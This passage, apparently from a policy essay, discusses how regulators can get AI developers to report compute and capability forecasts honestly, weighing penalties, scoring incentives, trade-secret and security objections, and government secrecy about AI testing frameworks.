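The incentive may be too small. If the full payment is $10 million, reporting 30% instead of 70% costs the developer $1.6 million on average, which a company with billions in revenue might pay to avoid a new regulation. Smaller distortions cost much less because the cost grows with the square of the error. Reporting 65% instead of 70% costs $25,000 on average. The rule also needs someone other than the developer to decide whether the event has happened, which brings back the problem of vague tiers.

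The formula doesn't work for a number that nobody will ever observe independently, such as past growth in efficiency, so the regulator has to rely on checks and penalties. A developer that cares only about money will report honestly if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what it would gain by lying. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Even if that penalty applied to a false compute figure, a one-in-ten chance of detection would deter only lies worth less than $100,000. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, which is still small.

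Regulators can offer companies rewards other than money. The EU Code lets a developer deliver its full model report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. Because rivals release models every few weeks, a developer may value launching before the report is finished more than any payment a regulator could afford. The AI Office could make accurate past estimates part of its test for good faith.

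### Objections from companies and security officials

Companies most often object that the figures are trade secrets. Maksimov reports that few data-centre companies publish comprehensive electricity figures because they consider the details proprietary. This concern is partly sound, because a rival that knew how much compute a model took could compare that with the model's public test scores and calculate how efficient the developer's methods were. But the rival wouldn't learn the methods themselves, and if the figure were published a year late, the developer might already have replaced them.

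Security officials have a stronger case against a central file, because a spy who broke into one regulator's system could get every developer's compute, efficiency and plans at once. The California Legislature justified keeping its reports secret partly on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety. The EU's form reduces the danger by leaving most figures with the developer until the AI Office asks for them, and the Code has developers send unpublished reports through a secure channel. Forecasters also need very little of what a spy would want. Two compute totals a year apart would be enough to distinguish the two histories without revealing model weights, designs or training data.

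Disclosure rules that apply on release could lead companies to keep their best models private, a concern raised by a reader of the Transformer article on AI transparency. Legislators can counter this by applying the rules to training runs instead. SB 53 partly addresses the problem because its quarterly summaries cover internal use. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risks, so a company would not necessarily have to report that a private model was rapidly speeding up its research.

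Developers may also fear that officials or investors will treat a private estimate as a promise. The Code states that information about future developments is subject to change, which protects a company that guesses wrong. A regulator should still ask why an estimate has moved by years, and can do so easily because the Code requires a log of changes with every updated framework.

### Governments' own material

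Governments that ask companies for figures often keep their own work secret. In early November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the US administration would not disclose information about its arrangements for testing advanced models. Agencies have good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the framework's basic terms, such as which developers take part, which kinds of ability the government measures and what it does with the results. The UK AI Security Institute keeps its dangerous test tasks secret but still publishes trends.

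The EU publishes its blank documentation form and the full text of the Code. Outsiders can't read a developer's answers, but they know what officials may ask, how precise the answers must be and who receives them. For example, they can see that a national authority receives compute rounded to the nearest power of ten and energy use rounded to two significant figures, and can argue that compute should be reported more precisely or energy less so. Critics of the US framework have no comparable document.
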